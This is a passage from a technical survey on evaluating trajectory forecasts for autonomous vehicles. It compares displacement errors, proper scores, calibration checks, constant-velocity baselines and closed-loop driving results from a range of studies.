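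The guarantee also doesn't make a forecast useful. At the fork, the mean-path forecaster's errors are 2.4 and 5.6 m on the two branches, so conformal prediction draws a circle with a radius of 5.6 m. The circle always contains the car, but its center is a point where no car ever goes. For the main-branch forecaster, the radius is 8 m. The honest sampler needs only the two branch ends to cover the car's position.

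### Uncertainty in the world and in the model

Exchangeability fails when a forecaster is used in a new place, and calibration can suffer there even when accuracy doesn't. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues compared DSTIGCN trained on part of each pedestrian dataset with DSTIGCN trained only on the other datasets. With likelihood training, average ADE rose by about a tenth, from 0.56 to 0.62 m, but average calibration error rose from 0.109 to 0.196. Training with their own loss function also lost much of its advantage, as its calibration error rose from 0.056 to 0.152.

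Some researchers try to detect such cases by splitting uncertainty into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world as the sensors record it. For example, a car's past path may not show which way the driver wants to turn. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model, which may have seen too few similar cases, and more data could reduce it. The usual method is to train several networks. The average entropy of their forecasts, a measure of how spread out each one is, estimates the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between the forecasts estimates the epistemic part.

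At the fork, ten networks might all forecast 70% for the main branch and 30% for the other. The total entropy is then 0.61 nats, all of it aleatoric. If instead seven networks are certain of the main branch and three are certain of the other, the combined forecast and its entropy are the same, but all of the entropy is epistemic. Coverage and every score of the combined forecast are also the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't use them to check the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses entropy instead of variance because variance also depends on how far apart the branches are. A T-junction has a much larger variance than a fork, although both pose the same choice between left and right.

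Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (*Entropy-Based Uncertainty Modeling for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*, 2024) tested the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on damaged inputs. They combined three different vehicle trajectory models on the nuScenes driving data, then removed lane markings or parts of the recorded past to imitate faulty perception. On intact data, the best-of-5 ADE had a correlation of 0.38 with total uncertainty, 0.36 with the aleatoric part alone and 0.28 with the epistemic part alone. The prediction error rose on every kind of damaged input and the correlation mostly fell, so the uncertainty estimates became less informative in conditions where a planner needs them more.

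The epistemic part of the uncertainty was still the best warning sign. For all but one kind of damage, its median was above the upper quartile for intact data. A planner could slow down or hand over control when the epistemic part is high, but the threshold would have to be above that quartile to avoid false alarms on about a quarter of intact cases.

A stated spread can correlate with error and still give miscalibrated regions. Doubling every spread, for example, leaves the correlation unchanged but makes calibrated regions too large. In the highway paper, regions built only from the disagreement among five similar networks contained the car 25% of the time at the 95% level, and giving the networks slightly different designs raised this to 42%. The paper also reports an ECE of 0.08 for the more varied set, which can't be right. Coverage never falls as the level rises, so it is at most 42%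 at every level up to 95%, and the average gap between level and coverage must be at least 0.16.

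## Choosing and reporting metrics for a given use

The metrics in the previous sections measure different things, so an evaluator can't say which forecaster is best without first deciding what the forecast is for. At the fork, the choice of metric alone decides the winner. These are the scores at the last step, with six random samples per forecaster for minFDE and the miss rate:

| Forecaster | Averaged FDE | Averaged squared error | minFDE, K = 6 | Miss rate (2 m), K = 6 | Energy score |
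|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sampler | 3.36 | 26.9 | 0.29 | 3.6% | **1.68** |
| Mean path | 3.36 | **13.4** | 3.36 | 100% | 3.36 |
| Main branch only | **2.40** | 19.2 | 2.40 | 30% | 2.40 |
| Even sampler | 4.00 | 32.0 | **0.125** | **1.6%** | 2.00 |

Every forecaster comes first in at least one column, but the honest sampler does so only on the energy score. The two samplers had a miss rate of 0% when they submitted one path per branch, but six random samples sometimes all land on the same branch.

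### Matching the metrics to the use

A complete evaluation needs an accuracy metric in metres, a proper score to rank the forecasters, and a calibration check to find out whether the stated uncertainty is too small or too large. The best choice of each depends on the use:

| Use | Accuracy | Proper score | Calibration check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path, for display or tracking | FDE of the spatial-median path | The same FDE | Coverage of the search region |
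| A few options for a planner | minFDE and miss rate of six placed paths | Energy score of the weighted list | How often a path with a given confidence ends within 2 m, by manoeuvre |
| Risk map | FDE of the spatial-median path | Negative log-likelihood | Coverage of 90% and 99% regions, by manoeuvre |
| Simulated traffic | Scene-level ADE | Energy score of whole scenes | Ranks of speeds and gaps between cars |

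When a tracker loses a pedestrian behind a bus, it starts searching at one predicted position, so the distance from that position to the pedestrian matters most. FDE measures this distance directly, and it is a proper score if the forecaster reports the spatial median. If the tracker searches a region around that position, the evaluator should also check how often the pedestrian is inside the region.

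A planner that considers six forecast trajectories needs at least one to be close to what happens, and minFDE and the miss rate measure this. The planner also uses the confidences, for example to decide whether to brake for an unlikely turn. The energy score of the weighted list rewards well-calibrated confidences, and counting by manoeuvre can reveal errors like the even sampler's.

A risk map gives the probability that somebody will be in each patch of ground. The most dangerous error is a near-zero probability for a place where somebody then appears, and the likelihood penalizes this error most heavily. The 99% regions matter for the same reason, but checking them takes a lot of data because, if the forecast is calibrated, only about ten of 1,000 independent cases fall outside them.

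In simulated traffic, the cars react to one another, so a run can be realistic and still end far from the recording. A driver who waits two seconds longer at a junction may soon be 20 metres behind the recorded car. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) therefore uses ADE to measure similarity to human driving instead of accuracy. Its main metric is the realism score from Waymo's challenge for simulated agents, which compares distributions of behaviour and includes collisions and driving off the road.

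Forecasts need a calibration check even when several scores are good. In *What Does a Good Prediction Look Like?*, Wirth, Krane and colleagues trained two versions of a pedestrian forecaster, one on the average error along each path and the other on the largest error. The second version's forecasts looked better to them, but none of the three scores they tried reflected the difference. They then divided each forecast into ten elliptical rings that should each contain 10% of the outcomes, and used a chi-squared test to compare the actual counts with the expected ones. The test statistic was between 300 and 600 for the first version and between 5 and 15 for the second. A value above about 17 indicates a poor fit, so only the second version passed. They merged each forecast's components into a single Gaussian for this test, so it couldn't detect errors in forecasts with several separate peaks.

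### Fixing the protocol

Most of the ways to improve a score without improving the forecast come from details that papers leave open. An evaluator should settle these before running any model:

1. Decide whether the K paths are random samples or placed paths, and don't rank the two kinds together. If a procedure chooses the paths from a distribution, as in the policies of Knoche and colleagues, apply the same procedure to every model.
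2. Use the same K for every model, and also report K = 1.
3. Give the horizon in seconds and the number of steps, with errors at several horizons. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports the displacement error and collision rate every half second up to six seconds, so readers can see when a simulated car starts to drift.
4. State whether the minimum runs over each agent's paths or over whole scenes.
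5. Name the estimator. The energy score of random samples needs the version that divides by K(K − 1), and a likelihood from samples needs a stated bandwidth.
6. Describe which agents count, and how much of their past the model observes.
7. Add error bars for both the choice of scenes and the training.

The sixth point matters because a car often detects a pedestrian late. *Pedestrian Motion Prediction Evaluation for Urban Autonomous Driving* tested published models on recordings from a car in Tartu, Estonia. The best-of-5 ADE of one model, SGNet, rose from 1.39 m with eight past positions to 2.19 m with only two.

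The case-by-case differences used in the Diebold–Mariano test also give an error bar for the uncertainty due to the choice of scenes. Suppose the mean FDEs of two models differ by 2 cm over 1,000 independent cases, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5 m from case to case. The standard error is 1.6 cm, so the 2 cm difference could easily be due to chance. If many cases come from the same recording, resampling whole recordings gives a more realistic error bar.

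Training adds variation that more test cases can't reduce, because the same network learns different final weights from each random starting point. Suppose three training runs of one model have FDEs of 1.04, 1.09 and 1.11 m, and three runs of a second model have 1.06, 1.07 and 1.08 m. If a paper reports only the best run of each, the first model looks better, although its average is worse (1.08 against 1.07 m). If a model forecasts by drawing random samples, repeating the sampling with the same trained model also helps show how much its score varies.

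### Constant velocity as a baseline

Every table should include a forecaster that needs no training, usually a constant velocity model. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller et al., 2020) showed that this model could match or beat trained pedestrian models under some conditions.

The Tartu study came to a similar conclusion. It used 4 hours and 15 minutes of sensor recordings, in which the models received positions from the car's own detector and tracker instead of hand-corrected data. If each model could offer only one path, constant velocity had the lowest ADE:

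| Forecaster | ADE, one path | Best-of-5 ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | **1.61 m** | 1.61 m |
| PECNet | 1.75 m | 1.64 m |
| SGNet | 1.85 m | 1.39 m |
| GATraj | 1.87 m | **1.13 m** |
| MUSE-VAE | 2.59 m | 1.91 m |

As *FlowATC* notes, constant velocity's best-of-K error doesn't change with K. GATraj overtakes it when it can offer five paths.

The first column disadvantages some models more than others. PECNet and SGNet don't give probabilities for their paths, so the study picked one of their paths at random, and a random sample can have a 41% higher error than a point forecast made with the same information. PECNet was only 9% worse than constant velocity and SGNet 15% worse, so they may have had better information about where people would go. GATraj and MUSE-VAE do give probabilities, and the study used their most likely path, so their losses to constant velocity are more convincing.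 All four models had also trained on other data.

A fairer baseline for a best-of-K column makes several simple guesses. Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, tested one with six paths that vary how sharply the agent turns, accelerates or brakes. On data that none of their trained models had seen, this baseline had a minFDE of 4.32 m without any learning, 45% lower than the 7.85 m for plain constant velocity. In *TrajEvo* (2025), a constant-velocity model that samples several paths ranked second on ETH/UCY among the hand-designed and automatically designed rules. The best rule, evolved with the help of a language model, beat Social LSTM but not the strongest recent networks.

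The baseline also shows how much depends on which agents the evaluator scores. Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022), in *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles*, compared three models on the Waymo data. The challenge scores only about 7% of the trajectories, which the organizers selected partly for interesting behaviour. These are the minFDEs for vehicles, averaged over prediction horizons:

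| Model | Challenge trajectories | All other trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 10.47 m | 1.83 m |
| LSTM (one path) | 5.68 m | **1.11 m** |
| MotionCNN (six paths) | **3.86 m** | 2.30 m |

MotionCNN, which came third in Waymo's challenge, had higher error than a constant-velocity forecast on the ordinary trajectories, even though it was allowed six forecasts. It had trained only on the challenge trajectories, while the LSTM, a simpler network, had trained on both kinds. A car on the road has to forecast both without knowing in advance which is which, so a paper should report the errors for each kind separately.

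### Warning signs in a published table

- The table gives an ADE without a horizon or a value of K.
- Models that return one path share a column with models scored on their best of 20.
- The FDE is not roughly two to three times the ADE.
- The minFDE improved after a change in how the model draws its samples, but the table has no energy score.
- The energy score or likelihood is good but the table doesn't report coverage.
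- The lead over the next model is a few centimetres and there are no error bars.
- There is no constant-velocity row, or the row has one path where the others have 20.

Each of these is a reason to look for the missing information in the appendix or the code before relying on the ranking, but none proves that a result is wrong.

### Does a lower error mean better driving?

Forecasts for a self-driving car should be judged by how well the car drives when using them. Benchmarks are usually open-loop, meaning they compare forecasts with a recording. In a closed-loop test, a planner acts on the forecasts in a simulator, and the next forecast starts from wherever the car ended up.

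Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested eight forecasters in the SUMMIT traffic simulator, with 50 scenarios per forecaster in each experiment. They scored the driving on safety, speed and comfort. ADE on a fixed dataset had no significant correlation with the driving score. They also measured ADE during the simulated drives, where the forecaster affects how the car behaves and other cars respond to the car. This "dynamic ADE" predicted the driving score much better.

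The correlation between a forecaster's ADE and its driving score would ideally be −1. The reported changes in correlation imply that, with a simple planner, it went from about 0 for ADE on the fixed dataset to −0.77 for the dynamic ADE. With a more sophisticated planner, it went from +0.65 to −0.51. For eight forecasters, a correlation needs to be beyond about ±0.71 to be clearly different from zero, so the evidence is much stronger for the simple planner. The dynamic ADE is also of limited use for choosing a forecaster, because anyone who has run the simulation to measure it already has the driving score.

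Forecasting speed also affected driving performance. When the simulator ran in real time, constant velocity had the best driving score, 0.753, while a trained model called HiVT had 0.616. HiVT takes 24 milliseconds per forecast and constant velocity takes one, so HiVT leaves the planner less time to plan. When the planner had 30 times as long, the scores were almost equal, 0.761 and 0.753. An evaluator who cares about driving should therefore report the running time on the hardware the car will use.

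Bouzidi and colleagues looked at trained forecasters that are much closer in accuracy. They selected 50 scenes from a driving benchmark called nuPlan in which the car had to interact with others, and combined each forecaster with two planners. One planner uses only the most probable path for each agent. The other prepares separate responses to several paths and delays choosing between them. These are some of their results, where a driving score of 1 is perfect:

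| Forecaster | minADE, K = 6 | Driving score, one path | Driving score, several paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 0 m | **0.746** | **0.881** |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Simple motion rules | 2.23 m or more | 0.697 | 0.748 |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly higher error, but the second planner drove better with it than with MTR. Accuracy still mattered, since that planner scored worst with the simple motion rules, whose errors were several times larger. The choice of planner mattered more than the choice among trained forecasters. Even with perfect forecasts, the first planner did no better than the second did with simple rules.

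These differences are uncertain because 50 scenes is a small sample. With the second planner, MTR collided in four scenes (8%) and MTR-Mini in one (2%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The other cars also replayed their recorded movements without reacting, which removes the effect that Tran and colleagues found most important.

The two studies differ on whether forecasts need to be consistent from one moment to the next. Bouzidi and colleagues found that the one-path planner drove badly with AutoBot, whose forecasts kept switching between manoeuvres, so the planner kept changing its plan. Tran and colleagues found only a weak correlation between consistency and driving performance. A planner that replans around one path is probably more sensitive to such switches than one that prepares for several.

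The largest test compared scenes instead of forecasters. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues ran three trained forecasters with one planner in 9,059 scenarios from the nuScenes data. Across scenarios, each forecaster's ADE had a correlation of between +0.34 and +0.40 with the driving score, so the car tended to drive slightly better in scenes where the forecasts were worse. Larger errors can't plausibly have improved the driving. More likely, faster traffic increased both the displacement errors and the efficiency part of the driving score, which had a correlation of about +0.3 with ADE. Correlations across scenes don't show whether a forecaster with a lower ADE would drive better in the same scene.

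The clearest evidence for ADE comes from *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a Waymo study that trained 84 versions of one architecture, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on recordings of human driving. As the training budget grew, the training loss, the minADE and the number of failures in closed-loop simulation all fell. The study concludes that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, and attributes earlier negative results to comparing models that differed in many ways at once. But its definition of failure favours this conclusion. A simulated drive failed if the car collided or if it got much further or much less far than the human driver, and a forecaster with a low displacement error is good at matching human progress.

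These results are consistent if displacement error is a reasonable guide to large differences and to progress within one family of models, but not to small differences between unrelated models. Most differences on leaderboards are small. Bouzidi and colleagues note that the error varies by less than 15 cm across the top 100 entries on Argoverse 2.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

One option is to keep the displacement error but give more weight to errors that would change what a self-driving car does. *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021) gives the example of a driver about to turn right next to the self-driving car. Two forecasts are equally far from the driver's actual path, but one cuts into the self-driving car's lane and would make it swerve.

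Ivanovic and Pavone argue that a metric for planning should distinguish such cases, not depend on any particular planner, and be quick to compute and easy to interpret. To build one, they first learn a cost function from examples of good driving. It gives a plan a higher cost the closer the plan comes to other cars or the more effort it takes. They then calculate how sensitive this cost is to each forecast position, and multiply each agent's ADE or FDE by a weight that increases with this sensitivity.

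In a head-on example, two forecasts both had an ADE of 0.075 and an FDE of 0.15. The reaction was 0.90 for the forecast that veered into the car's path, 0.21 for the one that steered away, and 0.57 for the other agent's actual path. The weight is 1 plus the amount by which the forecast's reaction exceeds the actual path's, so it is 1.33 for the dangerous forecast and 1 for the harmless one. This raises the dangerous forecast's error by 33%, although the paper gives the difference as 25%.

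This weighting adds a penalty for false alarms but not for missed dangers. Suppose the other car veers into the path but the forecast has it steering away. The reaction to the forecast is then lower than the reaction to the actual path, so the weight stays at 1 and the score is the ordinary ADE. Missing a danger is probably the worse mistake for a planner. The example is a toy simulation, but a follow-up, *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (Ivanovic and Pavone, 2021), reports that such metrics also gave a better estimate of closed-loop performance on real driving data.

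Da and colleagues propose a score called ED-Eva, which adds a reward for varied forecasts. A small network estimates the probability $P_c$ that a scene is critical, and the score is

$$P_c\cdot\text{GAD}-(1-P_c)\cdot\text{ADE},$$

where GAD stands for GMM-area diversity and is proportional to the area of an ellipse that summarises the spread of the forecast. On a quiet motorway the score is mostly ADE, and at a busy junction it is mostly spread. Its correlation with driving performance was +0.22, +0.27 and +0.18 for the three forecasters. These are the right sign, unlike those for ADE, but they explain only 3% to 7% of the variation in driving. GAD on its own had a correlation of +0.61 for one forecaster and −0.59 for the other two.

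GAD rewards spread whether or not the spread is right. If we add a scatter of 0.5 m in every direction around each branch end at the fork, the GAD at the last step is 1.85 for the honest sampler and 2.02 for the even one, so the even sampler scores better. A forecaster that scatters its samples around the whole junction with a standard deviation of 10 m gets 100. In a scene that the network rates as certainly critical, that forecaster would beat both, though it would be useless to a planner. GAD is also in square metres, so the formula adds areas to distances. A proper score already rewards spread when it is justified, and weighting scenes by how critical they are would not change that, as long as the weights don't depend on the forecasts or the outcomes.

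### Benchmarks that moved beyond distance

The large forecasting benchmarks still rank entrants by the distance and window scores described earlier. In their 2025 survey, Wang and colleagues call for evaluation that includes the planner's needs, closed-loop driving and errors from the car's own sensors.

Benchmarks for planners have gone further. A planner's output is the path that the car itself should take, and researchers used to score it by its distance from the human driver's path. The NAVSIM benchmark replaced this with a score based on driving rules:

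$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}+5\,\text{EP}}{12}.$$

NC measures whether the plan avoids causing collisions, and DAC measures whether it stays on the drivable area. The other terms cover time left before a possible collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). Leaving the drivable area makes the whole score zero, whatever the other terms are. A plan with a progress of 0.8 and full marks on every other term scores 0.92.

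Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for planners with their scores in the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. Across eight planners, NAVSIM's score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving. Across seven planners, they report a correlation of −0.36 for distance from the human path, but the ranks in their table give −0.14. For a sample that size, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.79 to differ significantly from zero, so neither value does.

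Progress was the best single predictor, with a correlation of 0.83, against 0.45 for avoiding collisions. SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, dropped from third place on NAVSIM to fifth in closed-loop driving, which was attributed to penalties for driving too slowly. Eight planners are too few to establish that the NAVSIM score works in general, and newer planners may just be better at both benchmarks. The result also concerns plans for the car's own path, so it doesn't show that a rule-based score would work for forecasts of other people.

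### The case for keeping ADE and FDE

ADE and FDE remain worth reporting. Anyone can check them because they require only the predicted and actual positions, not a density, a simulator or a choice of bandwidth. They are in metres, so a reader can compare an FDE of 2 m with the width of a lane, whereas an improvement of 0.3 in log-likelihood means little without context. Researchers have reported them together since 2016, so they are often the only way to compare a new model with an old one, provided the conventions match.

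ADE and FDE are usually adequate accuracy metrics for users who can act on only one path. They are also good at exposing gross failures, such as a model that does worse than a constant-velocity baseline in a new city. When a forecaster returns several paths, the evaluator can still calculate ADE and FDE from the spatial median of its samples and report them alongside the energy score and coverage.
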